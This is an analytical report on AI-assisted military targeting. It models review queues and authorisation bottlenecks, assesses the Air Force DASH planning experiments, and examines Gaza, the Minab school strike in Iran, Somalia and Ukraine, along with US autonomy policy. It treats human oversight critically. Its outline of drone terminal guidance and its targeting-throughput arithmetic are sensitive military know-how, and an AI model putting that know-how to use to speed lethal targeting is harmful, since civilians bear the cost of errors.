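P = A / (A + B), where A = (a^c / c!) × c / (c − a) and B = 1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)!

Suppose four reviewers need an average of three minutes per item, so together they can finish 80 an hour. If 60 items arrive per hour, the Erlang C queueing formula gives a probability of about 0.51 that an item has to wait for a reviewer. Dividing that probability by the spare capacity of 20 items per hour gives an average wait of about 1.5 minutes across all items.

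At 75 targets an hour, P rises to 0.87 and the spare capacity falls from 20 targets an hour to 5. This 25% increase in targets makes the average wait nearly seven times as long, at about 10 minutes. At 79 an hour, the wait would be close to an hour once the queue settled. Above 80, the queue never settles. At 100 an hour, for example, the backlog grows by 20 targets every hour and reaches 160 after an eight-hour shift.

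At 60 items an hour, reviewers are idle a quarter of the time. This idle time keeps the wait short, though a commander might take it as a sign that the cell has too many people. Larger teams need proportionately less idle time. Twenty reviewers who take 65 seconds per item can handle 1,000 items an hour with an average wait of about 18 seconds, even though they are busy 90% of the time.

The model underestimates waits for satellite data, because a single pass can produce the sudden backlog that Lowrance and colleagues want to avoid. If 60 items arrive together at the start of the hour and each takes exactly three minutes, the four reviewers don't reach the last ones for 42 minutes. The average wait is 21 minutes, compared with 1.5 minutes when they arrive at random through the hour.

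### Four ways to shorten the queue

A force with four reviewers and 75 items an hour can shorten the 10-minute wait in four ways.

| Change | New average wait | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Add a fifth reviewer | 1.1 minutes | Another trained analyst on every shift |
| Cut each review from 3 minutes to 2.5 | 1.6 minutes | Reviewers may catch fewer errors |
| Let 15 items an hour skip review | 1.5 minutes | Their errors go straight to the authorising officer |
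| Limit the software to 60 items an hour | 1.5 minutes | Some real targets appear late or never |

To compare how many errors each option lets through, suppose that 10% of the 75 items are wrong and that reviewers catch half of the errors they see. If they review every item, 3.75 errors an hour get through. If 15 randomly chosen items skip review, 4.5 do. Cutting the review time has the same effect if it lowers the catch rate from 50% to 40%. If the software can instead pick out 15 items of which only 2% are wrong, 3.9 errors get through. Skipping review can therefore add few errors, but only if the confidence scores are good enough to identify such items under current conditions.

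Limiting the software's output removes the queue only if the software also discards some detections. If it just holds them back, they wait inside the machine, where nobody can see how many there are. Raising the score needed for a detection discards some of them, but it also means more missed targets.

Adding staff preserves the quality of the review, so the comparison between 20 people and 2,000 can mislead. If a force treats 20 as the right size for a targeting cell and then raises the software's output, it has already chosen one of the other three ways to handle the increase.

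A shorter review does little harm if the time saved was not being spent on judgement. CSIS reports that Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, said in March 2026 that before such software, analysts spent 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. The estimate is rough and comes from someone with an interest in the programme, but it describes a real opportunity. On those proportions, an hour's work on a target included less than two minutes of analysis. Software that halved the gathering time would free 29 minutes, so the analyst could spend five more minutes checking and still finish 24 minutes sooner.

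The analyst gets those five minutes only if commanders don't fill the time with more targets. In RUSI's *AI at war in Iran* (2026), Noah Sylvia, a specialist in military AI, said the faster tempo of the Iran campaign had put commanders under greater pressure to create targets quickly. If commanders demand more targets after each gain in efficiency, the queue returns to its old length. Manson describes an artillery targeter who came to click "accept, accept, accept" as possible targets appeared, with little idea of why the machine had flagged them.

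### Why the bottleneck moves to authorisation

A targeting process can't deliver more targets per hour than its slowest step allows. Suppose analysts searching by hand find 10 targets an hour, four reviewers can check 80, and one officer, taking five minutes per strike, can authorise 12. Finding targets is the slowest step, so the officer can keep up.

The force then buys software that detects 1,000 targets an hour, a hundredfold increase, but the number of authorised strikes rises only 20%, from 10 to 12. A large backlog builds up because reviewers receive far more targets than they can check. If the force lets most targets skip review, the backlog moves to the officer.

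The officer could clear 80 targets an hour by spending 45 seconds on each, which leaves little time to assess proportionality or look at the original image. To keep five minutes for each target, the force would need seven officers, or 84 to authorise 1,000 targets an hour. Lowrance and colleagues' proposal to share authority among several officers and headquarters therefore works for moderate increases in the number of targets, but the officers have to coordinate because two of them might otherwise approve attacks on the same vehicle.

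Lighter review at earlier stages also leaves the officer more wrong targets to reject, and rejecting a target usually takes more effort than approving one. The officer may therefore need more time per decision while the force is trying to reduce that time.

If the force hires enough officers, the next limit is the supply of guns, aircraft and missiles. When authorised targets have to wait, staff must identify them again before firing, repeating part of the work that the force hurried through. It would be better to authorise targets only about as fast as crews can engage them.

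### The military case for speed

Commanders want a fast process because some targets move. A mobile missile launcher can fire and drive away. Suppose it stays for 20 minutes on average and is equally likely to leave at any moment. The chance that it is still there after t minutes is e^(−t/20). If the wait for review is 1.5 minutes and the rest of the process takes 10 minutes, the chance is about 56%. If the wait is 10.4 minutes, the average in the busier queue, the chance is about 36%.

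Delay also puts a commander's own troops at risk. Lowrance and colleagues argue that in a war between large armies, each side will try to strike the other's weapons first. If enemy artillery kills two soldiers every five minutes, four die during a ten-minute wait for review. If the reviewer finds nothing wrong, the review has done nothing to offset those deaths.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who led the US campaign against Iran, said that AI let leaders make "smarter decisions faster than the enemy can react", according to Chatham House's *The Iran war highlights the creeping use of AI in warfare* (2026). He said that some processes had gone from hours or days to seconds, and that humans would always make the final decision to fire. In ExecutiveGov's *DOW Turns to Automation to Yield Actionable Intel Data*, Greg Ryckman of the Defense Intelligence Agency says that adversaries are also fielding better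 sensors, and that long-range weapons need accurate intelligence much faster than before.

In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, told CSIS that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. Without software, people would never look at most of them. This volume is a strong argument for automating the first search, but it doesn't show how quickly anyone should approve what the search finds.

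The Pentagon has made faster decisions a long-term aim. *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (Bloomberg Government, 2026) reports that a March 2026 memo by Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg gave Maven stable funding as part of a plan to accelerate AI-enabled decisions. Maven had over 100,000 users by September, about five times as many as in May 2025, according to Harper's *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (2026). That total does not show how many users check targets.

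### What the Air Force's experiments measured

The best public measurements of machine speed come from the US Air Force's 2025 Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH) experiments in Las Vegas. The experiments tested planning, so their results apply to the choice of weapon and route, not to whether the software has identified a target correctly.

In DASH 2, held in the summer, participants chose aircraft and weapons for given targets. Major General Robert Claude of the US Space Force said that software took roughly eight seconds to produce ten options and operators took 16 minutes to produce three, according to The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. But some of the software's options would not have worked. For example, it might propose a weapon with an infrared sensor in cloudy weather.

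An official account on the website of Air University, the Air Force's education centre, is more favourable and reports that the software was about as accurate as people. Two companies' tools each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or 300 per problem. In one case, a single adjustment to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports 30 times as many options as human-only teams produced, while Claude's figures imply about three times as many, so the two comparisons must measure different things.

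Three hundred options per problem would create a review queue of their own. If 70% were valid, 90 would be invalid, and checking all 300 at a minute each would take a planner five hours. A planner needs only one good option, so a short, well-ranked list would be more useful.

DASH 3, in September, gave participants broader problems, such as moving aircraft from a damaged base or protecting a drifting ship. *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, an official report by Henley, states that the software produced plans in under a minute, while people took about 19 minutes. The best tool's plans were viable and tactically valid 97% of the time, compared with 48% for the human plans. The organisers saw no hallucinations (invented or irrelevant outputs).

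In these results, the machine was both faster and more accurate, which contradicts the assumption that speed always reduces quality. But the comparison favoured the machine in several ways. Colonel John Ohlund, who led the work, explained in Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in 'battle management' experiment* (2026) that the organisers had deliberately put people under stress and outside their normal training. They had to absorb about 20 pages of unfamiliar documents, and one was an airman with two years' training. The company behind the 97% had converted all the documents and spreadsheets into a form its software could use. The comparison also sets the best tool's 97% against a 48% that describes human performance in general.

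DASH 3 included weather, which had caused errors in DASH 2, only when staff manually announced events such as an airfield closure. Ohlund said none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use. He also said producing such plans is one of 13 steps towards a plan that a force can carry out. If all 13 took equally long, cutting one from 19 minutes to one minute would shorten the whole process by about 7%.

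The experiments are still good evidence that software can take over much of the search for options. They would be fairer to people if they used experienced planners working with familiar data on a normal working day, and harder for the software if it received incomplete and partly false information, as it would when facing an enemy.

### How faster cycles can multiply errors

Critics reply to the case for speed that less time for review means more mistakes. Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* attributes this view to many analysts. But the number of mistakes can rise even if the quality of review stays the same:

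wrong approvals per day = targets approved per day × share still wrong after all checks

If 2% of approvals are still wrong, a force that goes from 1,000 approvals a day to 5,000 will go from 20 mistakes a day to 100. To keep mistakes at 20 a day, it would have to reduce its error rate to 0.4% while working five times as fast.

Better software might make few enough errors to offset the higher volume. In DASH 3, 52% of the plans people made were unworkable, compared with 3% for the best tool, so the tool could have produced 17 times as many plans before it produced more bad ones than the human planners did. Nobody has published a comparable gain for identifying targets in war. Supporters of Maven argue that better intelligence spares civilians, but *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) found no evidence that the system's early use in Somalia reduced harm.

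Speed also affects how far a shared mistake spreads before anyone notices it. Suppose a faulty data feed places 2% of targets at the wrong coordinates, and staff discover the fault after six hours. At 10 targets an hour, about one wrong location gets through in that time, compared with 24 at 200 an hour. A fast process therefore needs faster feedback from completed strikes, but damage assessment often takes longer than six hours.

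Delay can also cause errors. A two-minute-old image is a better guide to who is near a vehicle than an hour-old one, and a review that ends after the situation has changed gives false reassurance. Cutting idle time between steps makes the information more current without shortening the review. Skipping the review also makes it more current, but removes the chance to catch a mistake.

Some critics think the debate about AI misses the main problem. Kevin Baker, in an essay summarised by Longreads (2026), blames a long-running effort to collapse the kill chain and reduce human decision-making. Lawfare blames a deeply flawed process for selecting targets, whether or not it includes AI. Both arguments imply that replacing the software would not help much if commanders kept the same speed goals.

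### Which targets gain from speed

The benefit of a faster decision depends on what happens during the delay.

| Target | What delay costs | Best use of the machine's speed |
|---|---|---|
| Missile in flight, or artillery firing on troops | Lives on one's own side, within seconds or minutes | Shortening the whole process |
| Launcher that will soon move | The target, and perhaps another attack | Moving it to the front of the queue |
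| Parked vehicle that threatens nobody | Little, while a sensor keeps it in view | Gathering evidence for an unhurried review |
| Bridge, depot or headquarters building | Usually nothing for hours or days | Repeating checks before approval and before the strike |

A force can handle urgent targets faster without rushing the rest. If a fifth of the 75 items that reach the four reviewers each hour are urgent and go to the front of the queue, the urgent items wait about 48 seconds on average, and the others wait about 13 minutes instead of 10. All 75 still get a full three-minute review. However, someone has to decide what counts as urgent, and the arrangement fails if commanders label most of their targets urgent.

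A building can become an urgent target too, for example if an enemy commander is visiting or if the opening attack of a war depends on surprise. But planners usually know about buildings long before they strike them, so they can check them in advance. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets on the first day against Iran, and one was a school in a former military complex, according to media reports cited by Al-Monitor. Rechecking 1,000 fixed targets for ten minutes each would take 167 hours of work, or a little over eight hours for twenty analysts.

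## AI-assisted targeting in Gaza, Iran, Somalia and Ukraine

The school that US forces hit on the first day of the war with Iran was a fixed building, so they had time to check it, and several people had the opportunity to remove it from the target list. In Gaza, officers reportedly approved each man whom an AI system had listed, but some spent only about 20 seconds on the decision. The software did a different job in each of four recent wars:

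| War | What the software produced | Human role on paper | Main public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaza, from 2023 | Lists of buildings and people to attack | Analysts examine each target before authorisation | Unnamed Israeli officers and military statements |
| Iran, 2026 | Ranked targets, partly from old intelligence records | Several reviews, then authorisation | Officials describing an unpublished inquiry, satellite images and a UN investigation |
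| Somalia, from December 2017 | Detections in drone video | A commander orders each strike | Casualty records and interviews |
| Ukraine | Steering for the last part of a drone's flight | The operator chooses the target | Accounts from manufacturers and analysts |

### Gaza: lists of buildings and people

The Israeli air force ran out of targets during the 2014 war in Gaza, and in 2019 the military set up a directorate to find more. One of its systems, the Gospel, searches surveillance data for buildings and equipment that armed groups may be using. It recommends them to an analyst, who decides whether to pass them on. Another system, Lavender, gives almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how likely they are to be a militant, according to the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham.

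Aviv Kohavi, who led the Israeli military until 2023, said that the directorate produced 100 targets a day during the war of May 2021, compared with 50 per year previously. Of the roughly 1,500 targets that Israel struck in those 11 days, only about 200, or 18 a day, came from the Gospel, so Kohavi's figure probably includes targets from other sources. In the war that began in October 2023, the military reported striking more than 22,000 targets by mid-December but did not disclose how many the software had recommended.

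A review of the 2021 war by the Jewish Institute for National Security of America, a Washington think tank, found that the Gospel had examples of targets but none of things that analysts had examined and ruled out, because the analysts had discarded them. Engineers need such examples to teach a model which ordinary buildings resemble military ones and to measure how often it raises false alarms.

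### Twenty seconds per person

In *'Lavender'* (2024), an article for +972 Magazine, Abraham reported the accounts of six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said that the system at one point listed as many as 37,000 men, and that the number depended on the score needed to count as a militant. The army approved the list for wide use after staff checked a random sample of several hundred names and judged about 90% of them correct.

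If the 10% error rate held for all 37,000 men on the list, about 3,700 were there by mistake. If the sample had 300 men, for example, the true number could easily be between 2,600 and 5,100. The sample measured whether a man was linked to an armed group, which does not necessarily make him a lawful target.

One officer said he spent 20 seconds on each target, handled dozens a day and added nothing except a stamp of approval. According to Abraham, the main check was that the target was a man, because the groups' armed wings have no women. This would catch a woman listed by mistake, but not the other errors the officers described, such as mistakenly flagging policemen, rescue workers, militants' relatives, and men who shared a militant's name or used his old phone.

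An officer who approved 60 targets a day at 20 seconds each would have spent only 20 minutes on them, so a review queue does not fully explain such short checks. One officer who defended the practice said that a junior militant did not justify the staff and time, so the army was willing to accept the software's margin of error. In the War College scheme, this would be a high setting of the risk dial, chosen because the target mattered little and not because Israeli troops were in danger.

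The officers also said that the army permitted 15 or 20 civilian deaths in a strike on a junior militant, and more than 100 for some senior commanders. A New York Times investigation in December 2024 supports the lower figure. It described an order from the first day of the war that let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians per strike. According to Abraham's sources, the army often attacked listed men at home with unguided bombs, after a system called "Where's Daddy?" signalled that they had arrived. Sometimes a man left before the bomb fell, and it killed only his family.

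Better review of the names would not have prevented most deaths of this kind. Suppose 100 strikes kill five bystanders each, and ten of the strikes target wrongly listed men. The strikes kill 510 civilians, including those ten men. A reviewer who removed all ten wrong names would save 60 of them, or 12%. The other 450 die beside men whom the software listed correctly, and saving them would require a lower limit on civilian deaths per strike, a smaller weapon, or a different time and place.

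The Israeli military called some of the claims baseless and said others reflected a flawed understanding of its rules and of international law. It denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is a militant, and described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence. It said its rules require analysts to examine each target independently.

An army can have such a rule even if its officers spend 20 seconds on a target. The six accounts support one another, but six officers may not be typical. The Guardian's report doesn't add independent confirmation, because Abraham shared the same testimony with the newspaper. Logs of how long each approval took and which files the officer opened would settle much of the dispute, but the military has not published any.

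Haaretz reported in 2026, from internal documents, that computers on board Israeli drones detect and classify targets in flight and determine which information to send to commanders. This software therefore also affects which scenes analysts can review.

### Iran: a thousand targets in a day

The United States struck 1,000 targets in Iran in the first 24 hours of the war, which began on 28 February 2026, and reportedly 13,000 by 6 April, according to The Next Web (2026). That is an average of about 340 a day. US Central Command, which ran the campaign, used Maven, in which Claude and other AI tools generated targets, ranked them and helped match them with weapons. Staff had prepared the first day's list beforehand, so that day's rate of one target every 86 seconds does not show how long anyone had to check each target.

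*Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg report published by the Los Angeles Times, gives the most detailed account of how the target list was prepared. It draws on officials involved in the Pentagon's internal investigation, who said that with Maven, much of the list-making that had taken staff hours in past conflicts took several minutes.

Humans were formally in the loop at several steps of the targeting process, which traditionally involves intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, lawyers, commanders and launch crews. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, said that "a human makes the final decision". He thought the military had obeyed this principle, but said Anthropic does not know exactly how the military used its models.

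### The school in Minab

The Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, was one of the first day's targets. Two Tomahawk cruise missiles hit the building and its grounds, according to the Los Angeles Times.

Most death tolls are between 150 and just over 170. The best documented is 157, including 123 children. It comes from a list of names that the monitoring group Airwars compiled over several months and describes in *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* (2026). Iranian officials first gave 168 deaths, and the Minab prosecutor later listed 156, including 120 pupils, according to Tehran Times' *Do not forget Minab*. The Arms Control Association gives over 170. In March, Fox News' *Hegseth announces Pentagon probe into deadly strike on Iranian school* (2026) quoted a journalist who objected that only Iranian government sources had confirmed any number,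 an objection that Airwars' list largely answers.

The school stood on land that had been part of a Revolutionary Guard naval compound, and the US target database still classified it as a Guard facility. People missed several chances to correct this:

- By 2017, walls and separate entrances divided the school from the base. A satellite image from 2018 shows brightly painted walls and a football pitch.
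- In 2019 an analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a tool that had no link to the main target database. Staff reviewed the building several times without updating the database, according to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*.
- The Pentagon's target-development software displayed warnings that the intelligence was years out of date. Officials ignored them for "expediency", three sources told CNN, as The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) recounts.
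- No specialist in preventing civilian harm reviewed the site. The Pentagon had cut Central Command's team from ten people to one and had chosen not to involve such teams in the planning.

The last of these reviews had been routine in recent years but was never compulsory, and the Los Angeles Times notes that it might not have raised doubts about the site. A recent photograph probably would have raised them. The Decoder, citing The New York Times, reports that the imagery was seven years old. The published US method for estimating civilian harm calls for images no more than 90 days old, so if that limit still applied, the imagery was about 28 times the maximum age.

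A confidence score would not have exposed the mistake, because the school came from an old database entry, not a new detection. The War College controller has no input for the age of a record. A rule that blocked every target without a recent image would have blocked the school, unless someone overrode it.

In a July letter, Senator Tim Kaine asked the Pentagon what formal procedures analysts have for reporting concerns about a target, and what happens to the target afterwards (Senator Kaine's office, 2026). The analyst had noticed the mistake in 2019, seven years before the strike, but the note did not reach anyone who could remove the building from the list.

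### Stale data, human error or AI

No official finding has established the cause of the strike. The Pentagon's full investigation began in March, and officials say it has been almost complete for months. In October, advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth said they intended to hold the report until after the November elections at the earliest, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. As of 22 November, the Pentagon had given no reason for the strike, according to 72news.ru (2026), a Russian news site summarising an article in The Atlantic. It does not appear to have published the report since.

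Unofficial accounts agree that the error began with outdated data. In March, The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary finding that Central Command officers had created the target coordinates from outdated data supplied by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The accounts also describe human error. People failed to correct the record, ignored the warnings and approved the target.

Staff fed the wrong record into Maven along with other potential targets, and the school was then among the recommended targets for the first day. The software therefore passed on a human mistake, and none of these accounts describes an AI model mistaking a picture of the school for a military base. Officials also told Bloomberg that some staff relied too much on Maven and expected it to flag stale or inconsistent intelligence, though it is unclear why.

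Palantir, which makes Maven's main software platform, said it is not responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault. After the strike, the company added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies. A person familiar with the work said these functions have already caught some anomalies.

In March, former military officials blamed humans rather than AI for the strike on a school in Iran, Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*. They were right that humans were the source of the incorrect record. But if staff checked less carefully because they expected the software to catch mistakes, human error and the use of AI are hard to separate. In *AI-Enabled Targeting and the Structural Strain on International Humanitarian Law*, Woodcock and Dorsey (2026) say it is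 a narrow question whether an AI system mistook the school for a military target.

It also matters who saw the warnings that CNN's sources described. If the people who approved the target saw them and carried on, more warnings from Maven would probably not have saved the school. If the warnings appeared only in other software, showing them in Maven might have helped. Requiring someone to resolve each warning before the target could advance would help in both cases.

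A United Nations fact-finding mission gave a different account of the intelligence, according to The Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*. It found that the United States had relied on inadequately verified information that a senior Iranian commander was at the site. Both accounts could be true if planners had an old record of the building and a separate report about the commander. The mission found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States had acted recklessly and that the attack was a war crime.

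The mission also concluded that the school was the intended point of impact, according to Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. This counts against a theory from Ihor Matviyuk, the Ukrainian drone maker. In a Military Times article on the Air Force Times website, he says the main problem was how close the military site was to the school. Matviyuk had no inside knowledge of the strike, but his other guess, that the missiles flew to the coordinates they were given, fits the later evidence well.

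### Somalia: more civilian harm after Maven arrived

Drawing on Katrina Manson's book, Shabibi writes that US forces introduced Maven at Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017, more than eight years before the war with Iran. They were fighting the armed group Al-Shabaab there. Engineers first trained Maven's models on thousands of hours of drone video from the country. The official in charge of integrating Maven told Manson that Somalia was "more of a free-for-all" than the better-known American wars of the time. The remark suggests looser supervision but doesn't show how anyone reviewed Maven's detections.

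Shabibi's analysis, which Airwars and The Intercept published together in November 2026, found that civilian harm increased after Maven's introduction. The Intercept's version, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (2026), adds that no evidence supports advocates' claims that Maven made targeting more accurate. The military keeps secret how many strikes used Maven, so outsiders can compare civilian harm before and after its introduction, but not between strikes that used it and strikes that didn't.

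Other things changed at about the same time. In March 2017 President Trump loosened the rules for strikes by designating parts of Somalia an area of active hostilities. US Africa Command counted 35 strikes in 2017, 47 in 2018 and 63 in 2019. Human rights groups also began to investigate the strikes more closely, so a larger share of the deaths may have been recorded.

There were nearly twice as many strikes in 2019 as in 2017, so total civilian deaths could have risen even if deaths per strike stayed the same. Even at a constant rate, some of the additional deaths would be a result of using Maven if the software made more strikes possible by finding more targets.

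The Somalia analysis is a good reason to reject confident claims that Maven spared civilians there, but it cannot show how many people would have lived if US forces had fought the same campaign without the software.

Shabibi also describes an attack in Syria for which the public record is more specific. In October 2019 US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of the Islamic State group, while most American sensors were watching it. Maven detected a vehicle nearby that human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two men died and a third, Barakat, lost his right arm. Barakat told NPR that they were on their way home from work at an olive press. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

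Maven correctly detected a vehicle, but the commander could not have learned who was in it from a confidence score, even one of 0.99. If Barakat's account is true, nobody would have noticed the vehicle without the software, and a human in the loop then made the fatal mistake. Better detection can therefore increase civilian harm if forces do not also get better at identifying who or what they have detected.

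### Ukraine: terminal guidance

In Ukraine, software often takes over after a person has chosen the target. Operators fly many small attack drones by video link, and jamming or a hill can cut the link just before impact. Terminal guidance lets the drone finish the attack by itself:

1. The operator flies the drone towards the target and identifies it on the video.
2. The operator marks the target on the screen, and the software stores what the marked part of the image looks like.
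3. In each new video frame, the software finds the part that matches best and steers the drone towards it.
4. If the link fails, the drone continues until it hits something.

The operator is in the loop for the choice of target, because the drone does not attack until someone marks one. After that, the operator is on the loop while the link works and the drone accepts an abort command. Once the link fails, nobody can stop the attack, but a drone with only terminal guidance does not search for a new target.

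The on-the-loop period lasts only 18 seconds for a drone flying the last 500 metres at 100 kilometres an hour. The supervisor in the earlier example needed 19 seconds to veto, so nearly all of the human control lies in the first decision. In 18 seconds a person can walk about 25 metres, which may be enough to get from a house to the vehicle outside. The software can also lose the marked vehicle behind another one and then follow the wrong one, so that the drone attacks something nobody chose.

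The military benefit seems to be large. Kateryna Bondar of CSIS reported in 2025 that this kind of autonomy raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to 70–80%. Her figures don't measure whether operators chose the right targets. If an operator mistakes a civilian lorry for a military one, the autonomy also makes the drone much more likely to hit it.

Terminal guidance is easier for software than automatic target recognition because a person has already identified the target. Matviyuk's estimate that automatic targeting captures fewer than half of the targets at the front is about recognition, so it does not show that terminal guidance is unreliable. A drone that searches for its own targets, as the Russian V2U reportedly can, removes the human choice that terminal guidance depends on.

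No public count separates civilian deaths caused by terminal guidance from those in attacks that operators steered by hand. In the best-documented abuse of small drones in this war, operators attacked civilians deliberately, and close human control did not protect the victims. In 2025 a UN commission of inquiry found that Russian forces had used short-range drones to attack civilians in Kherson province, with cameras that let the operators see whom they were attacking.

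### What a fair comparison would need

None of these wars provides two groups of similar strikes that differ only in how much human review they received. The use of AI in Somalia began alongside looser rules, and Israel expanded its use of AI while also permitting more civilian deaths. In Iran, the use of AI coincided with cuts to the staff who protected civilians and a demand for an overwhelming first day. Comparing different wars doesn't help much either, because checking whether a man belongs to an armed group is a different task from checking whether a building is still a naval base.

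Outsiders also learn mainly about the failures. Suppose one force has 20 planned targets based on outdated records. Its reviewers catch 19, and the force attacks a school because of the one they missed. Another force has no reviewers and only one outdated record, which also leads it to attack a school. Outsiders see one wrong strike by each force, although reviewers prevented 19 others by the first. Armed forces seldom publish the targets they reject, so outsiders usually cannot calculate how many errors reviewers catch.

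The strike in Minab shows that several human checks and a final authorisation do not guarantee that anyone compares the target with a recent image. One case cannot show how often that comparison is skipped, or whether the same staff would have made fewer mistakes without Maven.

Armed forces could measure the effect of review themselves. They could randomly assign targets that can wait to one of two levels of review, then have a separate team check every target against independent evidence before any attack. They would need about 2,300 targets in each group to distinguish reliably between error rates of 2% and 1%. The US campaign struck 13,000 targets in less than six weeks. The Pentagon could publish the error rates without identifying the targets.

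## What government policies and proposed rules require

The main US policy on autonomy in weapons does not require a human in the loop, and it barely covers software that only recommends targets, such as Maven, which handled the school in Minab as one potential target among many. Most other governments' published policies are even vaguer, and the United Nations talks are about weapons rather than targeting software.

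### Directive 3000.09

The Pentagon issued Directive 3000.09, the US policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012 and replaced it in January 2023 with a new version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (U.S. Department of Defense, 2023). Its central rule is that a weapon's design must allow for "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", but it doesn't define "appropriate". A commander can exercise judgment by deciding when and where to switch on a weapon that then attacks by itself.

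Even senior officers have misread the US Defense Department's autonomous weapons policy. In 2021 Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defences against drones, said it required a person to authorise the engagement at some point. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread* says he was "simply wrong".

The directive sorts weapons by who selects the target:

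| Category | Who selects the target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator, who picks an individual target or a specific group | A drone that steers itself to a vehicle its operator has marked |
| Operator-supervised autonomous | The weapon, while an operator can step in and end the engagement | Patriot in automatic mode |
| Autonomous without supervision | The weapon, with nobody able to stop it | A drone that goes on searching after its link fails |

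The boundary between semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons depends on how specific the operator's choice of target was. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but "any tank of this model" does not. The directive doesn't settle whether a formation that has scattered, like the one in the drone swarm example from Just Security, is still the group the operator chose.

Under US Defense Department Directive 3000.09, homing missiles that lock on after launch count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that "maximize the probability" that only the chosen targets are in view when the seeker switches on. The directive gives no figure for that probability.

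### Senior review, exemptions and waivers

Most autonomous weapons need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before forces receive them. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The under secretary for research joins them for the first, and the under secretary for acquisition for the second. A weapon with both autonomous and semi-autonomous modes counts as autonomous, so promising to use only the semi-autonomous mode does not exempt it from review.

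The officials must verify, among other things, that:

- the weapon completes engagements within the time and area its commander intended, and otherwise stops or asks an operator for further input
- testers have tried it in realistic conditions, including possible enemy countermeasures
- its displays make clear to trained operators what it is doing and how to switch functions off
- someone will monitor changes in its surroundings and its data that could cause failures
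- lawyers have reviewed it

The directive requires a new review after a substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment. This is one of its most useful rules, because a classifier can lose most of its accuracy when the sensor or the weather changes. But officials decide what counts as substantial, and a developer who retrains a model every few weeks may never make a single change large enough to qualify.

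Semi-autonomous weapons are exempt from the senior review. So are supervised weapons, such as Patriot and the Phalanx naval gun, that defend bases, crewed ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The exemption for these defences covers only "materiel" targets, meaning equipment such as missiles and drones, so a sentry gun that selected people as targets would need review. Supervised weapons that protect uncrewed vehicles from materiel targets are also exempt, as are autonomous weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment.

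The deputy secretary of defense may waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need, but the rule on human judgement and the duty to obey the law of war still apply. Section 1061 of the U.S. *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026* requires the Pentagon to report each waiver to the congressional defence committees within 30 days. The notice must give the reason, describe the weapon and state how long the waiver should last, and it may include a classified annex. The section sets no rule on how staff select or approve targets.

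Human Rights Watch (2023) called the directive an inadequate response to the ethical and legal risks of autonomous weapons. It wants a treaty, whereas the directive is an internal policy the Pentagon can waive or rewrite.

### The gap around targeting software

The directive applies only to weapon systems and excludes unguided munitions. If the classifier and other programs that handle the vehicle at the edge of the wood run on a headquarters server, and the howitzers fire unguided shells, the whole chain probably falls outside the directive.

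The same classifier would come under the directive if engineers built it into an armed drone to point out possible targets to the operator. The drone would be a semi-autonomous weapon, so it would not need the senior review, but it would still need rigorous testing, readable displays and a legal review.

This boundary is open to some argument because the Pentagon's dictionary defines a weapon system broadly, as a weapon and the related equipment it needs. A lawyer could claim that software that passes coordinates straight to a gun is related equipment. The Pentagon does not seem to have published such an interpretation.

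Excluding decision-support software made sense when the main fear was a weapon acting alone, because a person still has to order every strike the software recommends. It makes less sense when one program supplies a thousand targets and the people who approve them see little except its output. The Pentagon's 2020 AI ethical principles do cover this software, and they require staff to use "appropriate levels of judgment and care" and to be able to switch off systems that behave in unintended ways. But they don't require a person to check any particular output.

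### The targeting doctrine of April 2026

Joint targeting doctrine, the US military's official guidance on choosing and attacking targets, covers decision-support software. The Joint Staff approved a new edition in April 2026 but did not publish it. Bloomberg journalists read the document, and NDTV carries their report.

The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", where "a human initiates actions", and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". It adds that the speed of future wars and enemies' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems".

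These phrases define the loop by who starts an action, not by who approves it. "AI initiates actions" could therefore describe a program that begins tracking a vehicle on its own, which Maven's users would find unremarkable, or a weapon that attacks unless someone objects. It is unclear from the published quotations which the Joint Staff meant, though "completely autonomous" clearly means more autonomy than either.

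The doctrine also requires forces to avoid "over-reliance on AI output without human oversight". Commanders remain responsible for following the law of war whatever tool they use. The doctrine states that decisions made with AI need "unambiguous ethical guidelines", but it does not supply them.

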